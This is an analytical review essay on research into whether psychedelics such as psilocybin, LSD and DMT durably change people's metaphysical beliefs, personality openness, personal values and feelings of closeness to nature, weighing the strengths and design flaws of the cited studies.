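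Religious belief was just as stable. Of 657 people, 24.4 percent described themselves as non-believers before psilocybin and 25.4 percent afterwards, while the share of believers went from 46.1 to 46.6 percent. The shares also changed little among people who had never taken a psychedelic before. Some people may still have converted in each direction, since the totals would not show changes that cancelled out. An earlier retrospective survey by the same research group, which the researchers advertised as being about belief change, found a much larger change. In that survey, 36 percent of people remembered having been non-believers before the experience, and only 13 percent still were afterwards.

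Cherniak and Granqvist's *How Does Psychedelic Use Relate to Aspects of Religiosity/Spirituality?* also found little sign of conversion. They surveyed 9,732 British and American adults twice, two months apart (Dolan, 2025, *Psychedelics linked to religious disaffiliation—but not spiritual change—in large-scale study*). People who used psychedelics did not change in how religious or how spiritual they considered themselves. Despite its size, the survey could easily have missed a small average change. *Longitudinal associations between psychedelic use and meditation practices* appears to use the same survey, and only 100 of the people who answered the second time had taken a psychedelic in between.

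Cherniak and Granqvist also examined two groups of more than 11,000 British people, one born in 1958 and the other in 1970. Those who had ever used LSD or psilocybin were less likely to believe in God or an afterlife, the opposite of what the conversion stories suggest. But people who had used cannabis or amphetamines showed similar patterns, so the association probably reflects who takes illegal drugs more than what psychedelics do to belief.

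Several differences could explain why Timmermann and colleagues found a shift away from physicalism and Nayak and colleagues did not. Everyone in Timmermann's survey planned to attend a guided session, whereas only 2 to 4 percent of Nayak's participants took psilocybin in a ceremony. Nayak and colleagues found that a ceremonial setting made no difference, but they had too few ceremony participants to test this well. About 43 percent of Timmermann's 122 participants were first-time users, compared with 13 or 14 percent of Nayak's. Among first-time users alone, Nayak and colleagues did find that materialism fell by 0.27 standard deviations after two to three months.

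The questions also differed. Timmermann's questionnaire included several statements about other realms and supernatural events, which Nayak and colleagues didn't ask about. A person could become more willing to believe that other dimensions exist without changing their answer to an abstract question about mind and matter. The most plausible reading of the two studies together is that psychedelics move some people away from physicalism, especially newcomers or people in a setting that encourages it, but hardly change the views of most experienced users.

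### Whether the new beliefs make people feel better

In the survey by Timmermann and colleagues, people who moved further from physicalism tended to report larger gains in well-being at four weeks and at six months. The evidence from the trial was weaker. Among patients whose depression had at least halved, those who had taken psilocybin shifted more than those who had taken escitalopram, but the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference included zero (−0.17 to 1.26).

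Non-physicalist beliefs might comfort people, as religious beliefs can. Timmermann and colleagues also consider whether people benefit from holding their old metaphysical beliefs less rigidly, whatever they believe instead. Improved mood could also change beliefs, since people who feel better may find it easier to see the universe as meaningful.

Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern (2024), in *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*, asked whether some non-physicalist beliefs matter more than others. They gave 42 metaphysical statements to 701 people who had taken a psychedelic at least once. The answers formed two factors, named Idealism and Materialism. People who used psychedelics more often scored higher on Idealism, and those with higher Idealism scores reported greater well-being. Neither Materialism nor a general score for non-physicalist beliefs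 statistically linked drug use to well-being in this way.

Jylkkä and colleagues measured everything at one time, so their data can't show that psychedelics made anyone an idealist or that idealism made anyone happier. Their preregistered plan did not include well-being, and they say it is still unclear what their Idealism factor means. If psychedelics improve well-being by making people more idealist, people should become more idealist after taking them. Nayak and colleagues found no such change in their prospective study, although they used only one statement about idealism and the Idealism factor may cover much more.

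Two other studies give reason to doubt that new metaphysical beliefs are the main source of the benefits. *Connectedness as a candidate pathway linking psilocybin retreat experiences to sustained wellbeing* (Åkesson, Granqvist and colleagues, 2026) followed 173 people who attended psilocybin retreats in the Netherlands. Those whose spirituality increased tended to feel better, but this increase no longer independently predicted wellbeing once the researchers accounted for changes in anxiety, absorption and how connected people felt to themselves, others and the world. The study had no control group, and only 56 people remained after a year.

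*Embracing change* compares long-term users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from the Amazon, with people who don't use it. The philosopher Chris Letheby had described a theory that psychedelics reduce the fear of death by strengthening non-physicalist beliefs. The results on beliefs went against that theory. Acceptance of impermanence helped to explain the difference between users and non-users. Accepting that everything passes is partly a belief and partly an attitude, and it is compatible with physicalism.

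### How people describe a change of worldview

For *Learning from boundlessness*, Argyri, Fraser and colleagues (2026) collected written accounts from 90 people who said that psychedelics had changed them in significant and lasting ways. Given a list of possible effects, 72 percent ticked a shift in their metaphysical beliefs. When they described in their own words how their understanding of reality had changed, the most common theme, at 29 percent, was that nature now seemed more alive or communicative. Nine percent described moving away from reductionist or physicalist views, another 9 percent had become more religious, and 6 percent had become more agnostic.

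When the researchers asked people how their understanding of themselves had changed, 23 percent described a shift in their purpose and values. Such shifts also appeared in 11 percent of answers about reality and 17 percent of answers about intuition, where some people wrote about letting go of material concerns. Those who described new values often also wrote about the oneness of things or the subjectivity of reality, as one would expect if beliefs and values sometimes change together.

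These percentages don't measure how often psychedelics change people, because the advertisement asked for people who had changed. They also don't show how often both kinds of change occurred in the same person. About 65 people ticked the shift in metaphysical beliefs, and about 21 described new purpose and values in the question about themselves. These add up to only 86 out of 90, so the two groups could have had no one in common. The co-occurring themes make some overlap likely, but people writing the story of their own transformation may connect changes that happened separately.

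A change of worldview can also be frightening. For *Navigating groundlessness*, Argyri, Evans and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people who had struggled with questions about existence after taking a drug, in most cases a classic psychedelic. Fifteen described feeling that they or the world were unreal, and eleven had serious trouble working or studying. One interviewee, Emine, saw no point in showering because "we're all gonna die anyway".

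Eight of these people went from a materialist and atheist outlook to a spiritual one, and four left traditional religion for something more mystical or magical. Two moved towards science and scepticism as a way out of their crisis. Four lost faith in psychedelics, which had been central to their spirituality.

Cal, who had been considering becoming a rabbi, smoked cannabis without knowing that it contained the psychedelic DMT. The experience was terrifying, and no higher power came to help. Cal concluded that "if I want change to happen, I have to do it", and later became a pagan priestess. Cal could not have taken DMT hoping for a new worldview, so expectation is a less likely explanation here than in most cases. But the conclusion doesn't follow directly from the experience, and another believer might have taken the same lack of help as a test of faith.

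Another interviewee, Adrienne, was an atheist and a dominatrix before an extremely difficult psilocybin experience, and later took vows as a Buddhist nun. Unlike Hofmann's industrialist, she clearly changed how she lived as well as what she said about reality. It is harder to tell how much of this the drug caused, because all but two of the 26 interviewees described a period of upheaval, searching or personal difficulty before their experience.

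### Beliefs that evidence hardly settles

Most of the beliefs that changed in these studies concern questions philosophers have disputed for centuries. Jylkkä and colleagues argue that such beliefs are usually impossible to falsify, because several metaphysical theories fit the same scientific facts. A materialist and an idealist expect the same everyday observations, so someone who becomes an idealist after a psychedelic session is unlikely to see anything that proves them wrong. By contrast, someone who mistakes a wet road for a dry one will soon discover the error. Metaphysical beliefs may therefore be unusually easy for an intense experience or persuasive people to change permanently.

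Beliefs about which things are conscious vary in how well they can be tested. An insect's behaviour and nervous system offer some evidence about whether it has experiences, but there is no agreed way to test whether a rock does. These beliefs can also change how people act without changing their basic values. For example, someone who already cares about suffering has a new reason not to crush ants if they come to think that ants can suffer.

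There is some evidence that psychedelics have less effect on beliefs about questions with a more definite answer. In the survey by Nayak and Griffiths, belief in the Loch Ness monster stayed at 10 percent, and the share who thought that breaking a mirror brings bad luck fell from 10 to 5 percent. Belief in free will also stayed the same, at 74 percent, although it is as contested as any view about consciousness. Nayak and Griffiths take the free will result as a sign that people were not simply reporting whatever changes the survey seemed to invite. But people's expectations could produce much the same pattern, since psychedelics have a reputation for revealing truths about consciousness but not about the Loch Ness monster.

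Testable and untestable beliefs are also hard to separate. In another retrospective survey, described by Jylkkä and colleagues, people reported a lasting rise in a group of beliefs that included the testable claim that some people can predict future events. The prospective evidence is more reassuring. In *Prediction of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder and thought disturbance symptoms*, Carhart-Harris, de Wied and Kettner followed people before and after they took a psychedelic. After a month, magical thinking had not changed and delusional ideas had become less common. However, only 212 of the original 654 participants remained at the end, and people who had developed delusions might have been among the least likely to return.

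None of these studies shows that people lose ordinary factual knowledge, such as what their job involves or where their friends live. Seven of the 26 people interviewed by Argyri, Evans and colleagues reported psychotic or paranoid experiences. One of them was "slightly convinced" that the CIA would come for her because of what she had learned. This is a new false belief about an ordinary matter of fact, but it doesn't show that she had forgotten anything. Another interviewee, who used to read 100 pages a day, could no longer get through five, which sounds like a loss of concentration.

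Evidence for such a loss is lacking partly because researchers haven't tested for it. Nayak and Griffiths included questions about scientific knowledge in their survey, but people answered it only once, sometimes decades after the experience, so the answers couldn't show whether their knowledge had changed. The other researchers measured worldviews, moods and symptoms. A general-knowledge test before and after a dose, with a control group taking the same test, would be a simple way to check whether a drug that can alter someone's view of consciousness leaves the rest of what they know unchanged.

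## Changes in openness and personal values

Some evidence that psychedelics change what people care about comes from personality research, especially on openness to experience. Openness is only an indirect sign of someone's values, but a lasting rise would be remarkable because adults' personalities usually change slowly. People who became more open might then revise both their beliefs and their priorities.

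### The first reports of a rise in openness

MacLean and colleagues combined two trials from Johns Hopkins University with 52 healthy volunteers in total, all of whom took an active dose of psilocybin at least once. Average openness rose during the trials, while the other four personality traits did not change. Openness was still higher than at the start about 14 months later, but only in volunteers who had a "complete" mystical-type experience, meaning one that scored highly on every part of the questionnaire about such experiences.

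The psychologist Sanjay Srivastava criticised this analysis in a blog post, *Does psilocybin cause changes in personality?* In their first session, 32 of the volunteers received a comparison treatment, either Ritalin or a very low dose of psilocybin. MacLean and colleagues found a significant rise in openness among all 52 volunteers after their last session, but no significant change among the 32 after the comparison session. MacLean and colleagues did not test whether the two changes differed.

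Suppose openness rose by the same amount on both occasions, 0.3 times the standard deviation of the changes. With 52 people, the test statistic would be 0.3 × √52, or about 2.2, which is significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 32 people, it would be 0.3 × √32, or about 1.7, which is not significant. The published results are therefore compatible with an equal rise after the comparison treatment, though Srivastava doubted that this had happened.

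The result at 14 months had no control group, because by then everyone had taken psilocybin. MacLean and colleagues compared volunteers by the kind of experience they had, which researchers cannot assign at random. Those who had a mystical-type experience may have been more ready to change anyway.

A reader of the post suggested that the volunteers' very high starting scores made the result more convincing, since regression to the mean should have pulled those scores down. Srivastava answered that people might volunteer for a psilocybin study as part of a wider effort to broaden their horizons, in which case their openness could have gone up without the drug. He did see one reason to take the finding seriously. If the volunteers had simply expected psilocybin to make them better people, their other traits should have improved too. But they may have had expectations about openness in particular.

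LSD seemed to have a similar effect. In *The paradoxical psychological effects of lysergic acid diethylamide (LSD)* (2016), Carhart-Harris, Kaelen and colleagues injected 20 healthy volunteers with 75 micrograms of LSD on one day and a saline placebo on another, with half receiving the LSD first. Two weeks after LSD, but not after the placebo, the volunteers were more open and more optimistic. Their scores for delusional thinking had not changed.

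All 20 had taken a psychedelic before, and they had used LSD 14 times on average, so few can have mistaken the saltwater placebo for LSD. The researchers also knew who was getting which. The design could also have hidden part of a real effect. If LSD raises openness for months, the ten people who took it first would still have had higher scores when they filled in the questionnaire after the placebo. Carhart-Harris and colleagues recognised this and used only the people who had the placebo first, about ten of them, to check whether taking part was enough to change the scores.

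### Later tests of openness

*Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* (Erritzoe, Roseman and colleagues, 2018) reports on 20 depressed patients who took 10 mg of psilocybin and then 25 mg a week later. Three months afterwards, the patients were more open, more extraverted and less neurotic. Unlike MacLean and colleagues, the researchers did not find that openness rose more in people who had a stronger peak experience. The study had no control group, so the patients might have become more open because they were less depressed.

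Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, with the same 59 patients whose metaphysical beliefs Timmermann and colleagues had studied. They predicted that openness would rise only with psilocybin. After six weeks, openness had risen in both groups, by 0.23 with psilocybin and 0.28 with escitalopram, and the difference was not significant. Six months after the start, neither group showed a lasting rise.

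The rise in openness with escitalopram is surprising. Weiss and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 81 studies of drug treatments that found no change in openness after correcting for small-study bias. The cause may have been something the two groups shared, such as the psychological support or the experience of joining a psychedelic trial. With about 30 patients in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so psilocybin could still have had a moderate extra effect, although the estimate slightly favoured escitalopram.

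Changes in personality during treatment are not unusual. Scientific American describes a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies in which psychotherapy and medication both increased emotional stability. The average increase was about as large as the rise in openness reported after psilocybin. Psychedelics may work faster than these treatments, but a change in a personality trait does not by itself show that they have a special power to transform people.

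The best controlled evidence for a rise in openness comes from a double-blind trial with 84 adults who had alcohol use disorder, all of whom received psychotherapy. Calder and colleagues cite the trial for a lasting fall in neuroticism, but openness also rose more with psilocybin than with the antihistamine used as a placebo. The rise came mainly from the facets for fantasy and feelings, so even this result gives little reason to think that the patients' values changed.

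Healthy volunteers have shown less change. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* describes a later placebo-controlled trial by the Johns Hopkins group in which openness had not changed significantly a month after psilocybin. In Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues' trial, people who took 25 mg gained 1.23 points more than the placebo group after eight days, on a 48-point scale. After 85 days the difference was 0.43 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.28 to 2.13. The interval implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the trial rules out a large lasting rise, but not a moderate one.

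Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues suggest that they failed to repeat the earlier finding because 37 percent of their participants had taken psilocybin before. Their participants were also unusually open at the start, averaging 34.4 compared with a norm of 26.5. The researchers don't think these high scores explain the failure, because volunteers in the earlier studies had high scores too.

Studies of first-time users should find clearer changes if previous use were the main reason for the weak results. *Psychedelics may cause slight personality changes* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study of German university students who tried a psychedelic for the first time. Over a year, they showed a small relative rise in openness and fall in conscientiousness. Both differences became less certain once the researchers accounted for other factors, and neither was clearly specific to psychedelics. Students who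 start taking drugs may also be changing their friends and habits.

Reviews have found similar results. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon* covers nine studies that gave broad personality tests soon after a dose, and only one found an increase in openness. Calder and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Solaja and colleagues that found no overall effect on neuroticism in controlled studies. Calder's group concludes that experiments as a whole show no reliable change in this or other personality traits, whereas surveys of people who take the drugs outside experiments tend to find lower neuroticism. These surveys are less able to rule out the effects of expectation or changes that were already under way.

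One dose now seems unlikely to reliably make healthy people more open for a year, though it may make them slightly more open for a few weeks. Psilocybin combined with psychotherapy may have a larger effect on some patients. Asking people directly about their values is a better way to find out whether psychedelics change what they care about.

### Early studies of values

Savage and colleagues published a study of LSD therapy and patients' values in 1966. A year later, McGlothlin and colleagues published a controlled study in which healthy volunteers claimed lasting changes that psychological tests did not confirm. *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* describes a ten-year follow-up of 247 people who had taken LSD, some of them in psychotherapy. Only the 23 percent who later took LSD again showed positive changes in personality. The further doses may have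 caused those changes, but people who liked what LSD had done for them were probably also more likely to take it again.

The Johns Hopkins psilocybin trials produced a similar mismatch. At a follow-up 14 months after a high dose, the 36 participants attributed lasting improvements in their attitudes and behaviour to psilocybin. But their scores on tests of personality, spiritual well-being and maturity of religious faith had not changed significantly since before the trial.

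The group's next trial, with 18 participants, provided stronger support for lasting change. *Psilocybin occasioned mystical-type experiences* (Griffiths, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found that participants' ratings of how they had changed were as high at 14 months as they had been earlier in the study. People who knew the participants gave ratings consistent with these. Higher doses generally had larger effects, as would be expected if the drug caused the changes. However, higher doses also make unblinding more likely, and expectations can influence friends' ratings as well as participants' own.

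The staff may have encouraged such reports. According to Schmid and Liechti's *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*, Johns Hopkins staff in an earlier trial spent eight hours preparing each volunteer and said they expected the session could increase personal awareness and insight.

Schmid and Liechti paid their own volunteers and did not give them this message. A year after a single dose of LSD, the 16 volunteers still reported positive effects, including greater altruism, although their personality scores had not changed. Encouragement from staff is therefore unlikely to be the only reason people say a psychedelic has changed them. Such reports could still be mistaken, since the volunteers could have picked up the same expectations elsewhere.

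### Life changes after psilocybin or placebo

Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues analysed the same kind of report in a larger trial with a placebo group. The researchers randomly assigned 89 healthy adults to 25 mg of psilocybin (30 people), 10 mg (30 people) or a placebo (29 people). *The effects of psilocybin on cognitive and emotional functions in healthy participants* (Rucker, Marwood and colleagues, 2022) gives the trial's main results and describes the sessions. Up to six people took their capsules together in one room, with curtains between the beds and a therapist for each person. Most effects wore off within about six hours.

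Participants completed the Life Changes Inventory twice, 8 and 85 days after the dose. The table gives the difference between each psilocybin group and the placebo group on the inventory's scale from −2 to +2. An asterisk marks a difference whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero.

| Reported change in | 10 mg, day 8 | 10 mg, day 85 | 25 mg, day 8 | 25 mg, day 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
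| Appreciation for life | 0.61* | 0.63* | 0.45* | 0.52* |
| Self-acceptance | 0.67* | 0.51* | 0.53* | 0.52* |
| Concern for others | 0.39* | 0.38* | 0.43* | 0.51* |
| Quest for meaning | 0.40* | 0.39* | 0.40* | 0.35* |
| Spirituality | 0.32* | 0.40* | 0.24 | 0.37* |
| Concern with worldly achievement | −0.20* | −0.25* | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Concern with social and planetary values | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17* | 0.13 |
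| Appreciation of death | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Religiousness | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Some of these differences are large by the usual standards of psychology. For concern for others at 25 mg on day 85, the confidence interval (0.25 to 0.77) implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so *d* is about 1. The change itself was more modest, as the average answer in that group was 0.66, between no change and the first step of increase.

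Chance can't explain the whole pattern. Of the 36 comparisons in the table, 22 were significant, but only about two would be if psilocybin had no effect on the answers. Chance could explain isolated results, such as the rise in concern with social and planetary values, which was significant for only one dose on one day. The fall in concern with worldly achievement is also uncertain, because it was significant only at the lower dose.

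The 25 mg dose had no more effect than 10 mg, which is odd if the drug changes people's values directly. Unblinding is one possible explanation. Rucker and colleagues recorded visual hallucinations in 70 percent of people who took 25 mg, 60 percent of those who took 10 mg and 7 percent of the placebo group. Most people at either dose could therefore have worked out that they had taken psilocybin, and might have expected to change as a result. However, people who had used psilocybin before reported no more change overall than first-time users. They might have reported more if expectations from past use were inflating the answers.

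The reported changes were related to what people had experienced during the session. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues measured "oceanic boundlessness", a pleasant state that includes euphoria and feelings of unity. Among people who took psilocybin, those with higher scores tended to report more life changes, with a correlation of 0.51 on day 8 and 0.31 on day 85. Anxious ego dissolution was not related to the total amount of reported change, so intensity alone did not predict more change. In the studies of metaphysical belief, by contrast, people with stronger mystical-type experiences did not change more.

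The researchers also estimated how much of psilocybin's effect on the answers came through oceanic boundlessness. They calculated how much the drug raised oceanic boundlessness and how strongly oceanic boundlessness predicted reported change among people given the same treatment, then multiplied the two to get the indirect effect. For the 10 mg group on day 8, the indirect effect was 0.30 and the remaining direct effect was 0.27, so oceanic boundlessness accounted for 0.30/0.57, or 53 percent, of the total. For the 25 mg group, the share was 69 percent. By day 85, the shares had fallen to 39 percent for 10 mg and 51 percent for 25 mg.

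These percentages do not prove that the experience changed people's values, because nobody randomly assigned participants to feel oceanic boundlessness, and the same people rated both the experience and its consequences. Someone who tends to describe things enthusiastically would score highly on both questionnaires. Changes in hearing, such as auditory hallucinations, statistically explained the day 8 rise in concern with social and planetary values, a result that is even harder to interpret causally. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues suggest that people may find such hallucinations meaningful, as they do music, but the association may be due to chance, given how many variables were tested.

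Rucker and colleagues used questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility. They also measured social value orientation by asking participants to choose how to divide resources between themselves and someone else, which is a better check on their answers about concern for others. A larger angle on this measure means more generous choices. Participants completed it before the dose and on days 8 and 85.

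By day 85, the angle had risen by 0.1 degrees in the 10 mg group and fallen by 0.9 degrees in the 25 mg group and 3.3 degrees in the placebo group. Relative to placebo, the psilocybin groups became 3.4 and 2.4 degrees more generous, but both confidence intervals included zero. A small benefit is possible, but it would be an unusual kind of increase in concern for others, because the people who took psilocybin made almost the same choices as before and only the placebo group became noticeably less generous.

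### Values rated before and after

Calder and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of twelve areas of life shortly before they took a psychedelic or MDMA, and again one and four weeks later. The 74 people who answered at one week had taken such drugs a median of 12 times before. This time, most took psilocybin mushrooms, LSD or another psychedelic, and 14 took MDMA.

After a week, four of the twelve ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 10, had gone up. Spirituality rose by 1.04 points, family by 0.80, citizenship and community life by 0.68, and intimate relationships by 0.57. The effect sizes are about 0.3 to 0.5, calculated by dividing the test statistics by the square root of the number of people. The ratings for environmental issues, art and physical self-care did not change significantly.

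At four weeks, only the rating for family was still significantly above its starting level, by 0.57 points. Calder and colleagues conclude that the other three ratings had returned to baseline and that the drugs may briefly make some values more salient without transforming people. That is plausible, but the fact that those ratings were no longer significantly higher is weak evidence that they had returned to baseline. Only 58 people were left at four weeks, so the study was less likely to detect any remaining change. Testing directly whether each rating fell between the first and fourth weeks would be more informative.

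The study gives another reason to think the changes were temporary. If each dose permanently raised the importance of spirituality or relationships, very experienced users should have had less room for a further rise, but people's previous experience did not predict how much their values changed. The researchers note that each dose might instead add a small increment, even after many experiences.

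A general improvement in mood doesn't explain the ratings well. After one week, four values had risen but neuroticism was unchanged. By four weeks, neuroticism was lower, but three of those values were no longer significantly raised. People whose neuroticism fell more did not show larger changes in any value. But neuroticism is not the same as mood, and people could have felt unusually warm towards others for a few days without becoming less prone to worry.

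The lack of a control group is more serious. The researchers recruited people who had already planned a session, and some may have done so because they wanted to think about their relationships or their spiritual life. The 45 percent who hoped for a spiritual experience did not raise their rating of spirituality more than the others did, which is some evidence against the idea that such motives explain the changes. But with so few people, Calder and colleagues could easily have missed a difference.

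Some evidence supports the change in how much people valued their families. Calder and colleagues cite interviews with patients in a psilocybin trial, all of whom described, unprompted, lasting improvements in family relationships. Relatives often appeared in their visions. A renewed interest in family might last longer than an interest in citizenship because relatives respond to it. Someone who calls a sister after a session may get a call back, and so have another reason to value the relationship.

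### Why the studies disagree about duration

Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues found that reported changes were as large after twelve weeks as after one, while Calder and colleagues found that most changes were no longer detectable after four weeks. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Appreciation for life and self-acceptance, which showed some of the largest changes in the psilocybin trial, were not among the areas of life in Calder's survey. The participants also differed, since the trial excluded anyone who had used psilocybin in the past year.

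But differences between the two samples can't explain why Rucker and colleagues found no significant change in empathy, social responsibility or generosity. They studied the same people as Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues, after the same doses and on the same days.

The main difference was that Kerr-Gaffney's participants judged their own change afterwards, and such judgements can have a different time course from repeated measurements. A man might rate the importance of family at 7 before a session, 9 a week later and 7 again after twelve weeks, which is a change of 2 points at one week and 0 at twelve. If a researcher instead asks him at twelve weeks whether his concern for others has increased since the session, he may remember how strongly he felt in the first week, or what he told the researcher then, and give the same answer again.

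People may also infer that they changed from how profound the session felt, and they may still remember that feeling after four weeks. *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin* describes a retreat at which some people took psilocybin and others took a placebo. Four months later, 85 percent of the psilocybin group ranked their experience among the ten most meaningful of their lives. Most of the placebo group compared theirs to experiences that happen once a month, once a year or every five years.

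The later reports could still be right if the session changed how people use the rating scale, because that shift would hide a lasting change in repeated ratings. This explanation works less well for Rucker's measure of generosity, in which people divide resources instead of rating themselves. People who had come to care more about others should have given more away, but those who took psilocybin hardly changed their choices.

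Such a measure can still miss some changes, since someone might care more about their children without becoming more generous to a stranger in an experiment. In the trial by Griffiths and colleagues, ratings from people who knew the participants also suggest that some changes were visible to others after more than a year. In a 2018 trial, the Johns Hopkins group combined psilocybin with meditation and other spiritual practices and reported lasting changes in prosocial attitudes. Regular practice may sustain a change that would otherwise be brief, in which case we could learn little from this trial about how long the effects of a dose last on their own.

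The before-and-after evidence comes from one small survey without a control group. It suggests that some values become more important to people for about a week after a dose, and that family does for about a month. Claims that a single dose changes people's values for three months or a year rely mostly on those people's own later judgement that they have changed. A controlled trial could test those claims by recording how people spend their time and money before the dose and a year after it.

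## Changes in relatedness to nature and in political attitudes

A patient in the psilocybin trial from which Lyons and Carhart-Harris took their data said, "Before I enjoyed nature, now I feel part of it." The remark is partly a factual claim, that the patient is part of nature, but it also suggests that nature now matters to the patient in a different way. Political attitudes can also mix beliefs and values, as some statements on the authoritarianism scale do.

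Relatedness to nature and political attitudes both mix beliefs with values, so they are an obvious place to look for evidence that one dose of a psychedelic can change the two together. Some evidence suggests that people feel slightly closer to nature after taking a psychedelic. The claim that the drugs make people less authoritarian has not held up.

### Who feels close to nature

The more often people have used psychedelics, the closer to nature they tend to feel. *From Egoism to Ecoism* surveyed 654 people who were planning to take a psychedelic. On a nature relatedness scale from 1 to 5, those who had never taken one averaged 3.52, while those who had taken one more than 100 times averaged 4.45. The correlation between past use and nature relatedness was 0.31, or 0.27 after adjusting for age.

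Part of this association must have another cause, because even the first-time users scored higher than students at a Canadian university, whose averages ranged from 3.00 to 3.34.

*Right-Wing Psychedelia* (Pace and Devenot, 2021) discusses two surveys from 2017 that compared psychedelics with other drugs. Nour and colleagues asked 893 people about their use of psychedelics, cocaine and alcohol. Those who had used psychedelics more were more open, felt closer to nature, and were more liberal and less authoritarian, whereas cocaine and alcohol use did not predict these attitudes. Forstmann and Sagioglou surveyed 1,487 people and found that experience with psychedelics, but not with other drugs, was associated with a stronger sense that nature was part of who they were.

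Forstmann and Sagioglou used the full 21-item scale, which includes opinions about conservation. Experience with psychedelics predicted how strongly people identified with nature (standardised coefficient 0.30) and how much they enjoyed being in it (0.26). The link with opinions about conservation was weaker (0.15) and not significant. Psychedelic users might therefore differ from other people more in their attachment to nature than in their beliefs about it, but the three estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

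A later survey, *Among psychedelic-experienced users, only past use of psilocybin reliably predicts nature relatedness*, makes it harder to credit psychedelics as a class with bringing people closer to nature. LSD acts on the same receptor as psilocybin, so if activating that receptor were enough, LSD use should also predict nature relatedness. One possible explanation is that people who like the outdoors are more likely to pick mushrooms or to prefer a drug that grows in the ground.

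### Before and after a dose

*From Egoism to Ecoism* also followed people over time. Average nature relatedness was 4.01 a week before the session, 4.13 two weeks after it and 4.12 after four weeks. Both rises were statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. People whose nature relatedness rose more also tended to report larger gains in well-being, with a correlation of 0.33 at four weeks.

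Two years later the average was 4.38, but only 64 people answered. The researchers suggest that feeling closer to nature may have led people to spend more time outdoors, which strengthened the feeling. They also note that people grow closer to nature as they age, and that those who had changed most may have been more willing to take part again.

Further drug use is another possible cause, since 47 of the 64 had taken a psychedelic again. The number of extra experiences barely correlated with the change between four weeks and two years (*r* = 0.06), but only 35 people had answered both times, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about −0.28 to 0.38.

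The patients studied by Lyons and Carhart-Harris showed a larger change. Seven men with treatment-resistant depression took 10 mg of psilocybin and then 25 mg a week later. A week after the second dose, their average nature relatedness had risen from 3.67 to 4.14. It was 4.12 among the six who answered 7 to 12 months later. Seven healthy people who received no treatment stayed at about 4.02.

The patients' relatedness to nature started below that of the healthy group and ended slightly above it. This increase may reflect their recovery from depression, since their depression scores also fell, from 19.4 to 12.3. Lyons and Carhart-Harris found no correlation between the two changes, but with seven patients, a correlation would have to be about 0.75 to be statistically significant.

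In *Effects of DMT on mental health outcomes in healthy volunteers* (Timmermann, Zeifman and colleagues, 2024), 13 people received an injection of saline placebo and, at a later session, one of DMT. Their nature relatedness a week after DMT did not differ significantly from their scores a week after the placebo. In a second group of 17 people, scores had risen two weeks after DMT, but the rise was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

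This is only weak evidence against an effect. The groups were small, everyone had taken psychedelics before, and injected DMT lasts about 20 minutes, compared with several hours for psilocybin. The volunteers were also taking part in brain-imaging research, and the second group received the drug inside a scanner.

*Catalyst for change*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in which "connectedness" rose more with psilocybin than with escitalopram over six weeks. But this term usually covers connection to oneself and to other people as well as to the world, so patients could have scored higher because they felt closer to their families. In the survey by Calder and colleagues, ratings of environmental issues had not changed significantly.

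### Whether the surroundings matter

Any increase in nature relatedness after taking a psychedelic might be larger when people take the drug outdoors. In *From Egoism to Ecoism*, people who had access to nature during their psychedelic session rated how much it had influenced their experience. Among participants who started with below-average nature relatedness, those who gave higher ratings tended to show larger gains in nature relatedness two weeks later (*r* = 0.36). Greater ego dissolution also predicted larger gains, but less strongly (*r* = 0.20).

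The article's title calls the effect "context-dependent", but the evidence for this is limited. In a regression model that included several aspects of the experience, the influence of nature just missed significance among the low scorers (*p* = 0.058) and did not predict change in the whole sample. The researchers could not check where people had been, so they relied on people's own ratings of nature's influence. Someone deeply moved by the trees would probably rate that influence highly and score higher on nature relatedness afterwards, even if another person in the same wood felt nothing.

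Natural surroundings are evidently not essential. Lyons and Carhart-Harris's patients took psilocybin in a dimly lit clinical room with music and some flowers, and their scores rose more than those of the survey respondents. To test whether contact with nature increases the drug's effect, researchers could randomly assign people to a psychedelic or a placebo, and to a session with or without such contact.

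### Knowledge and behaviour

Someone can feel part of nature without knowing more about it or treating it better. Sagioglou and Forstmann (2022), in *Psychedelic use predicts objective knowledge about climate change*, tested knowledge directly because stereotypes about psychedelic users might influence how people rate their own attitudes. People who want to seem environmentally minded can exaggerate their concern more easily than they can guess the right answers to factual questions.

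Among 641 people, those with more experience of psychedelics, mainly psilocybin, knew more about climate change, even after the researchers controlled for age, education and other drug use. Nature relatedness statistically accounted for part of this link. Psychedelic use was linked to concern about climate change only indirectly, through nature relatedness.

Psilocybin can't teach anyone climate science, so if it contributed to users' greater knowledge of climate change, it must have done so indirectly. Someone who came to care more about nature might have read more about threats to it, in which case a change in values would have led to a change in factual beliefs. But the researchers surveyed people only once, and well-informed environmentalists may be more likely to try psilocybin. PsyPost's *Psychedelic users tend to have greater objective knowledge about climate change* points out that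 the survey didn't measure people's behavior.

Most reports of changed behaviour come from users themselves. In their 2017 survey, Forstmann and Sagioglou asked about household energy and water use, waste, transport and shopping. People with more psychedelic experience reported greener habits, and their stronger identification with nature statistically explained the link. In an earlier retrospective survey described in *From Egoism to Ecoism*, all 150 users felt more connected to nature after taking psychedelics, more than half reported greener behaviour, and 16 percent had changed career. Since every respondent reported feeling more connected to nature, the survey probably attracted people who had experienced that benefit.

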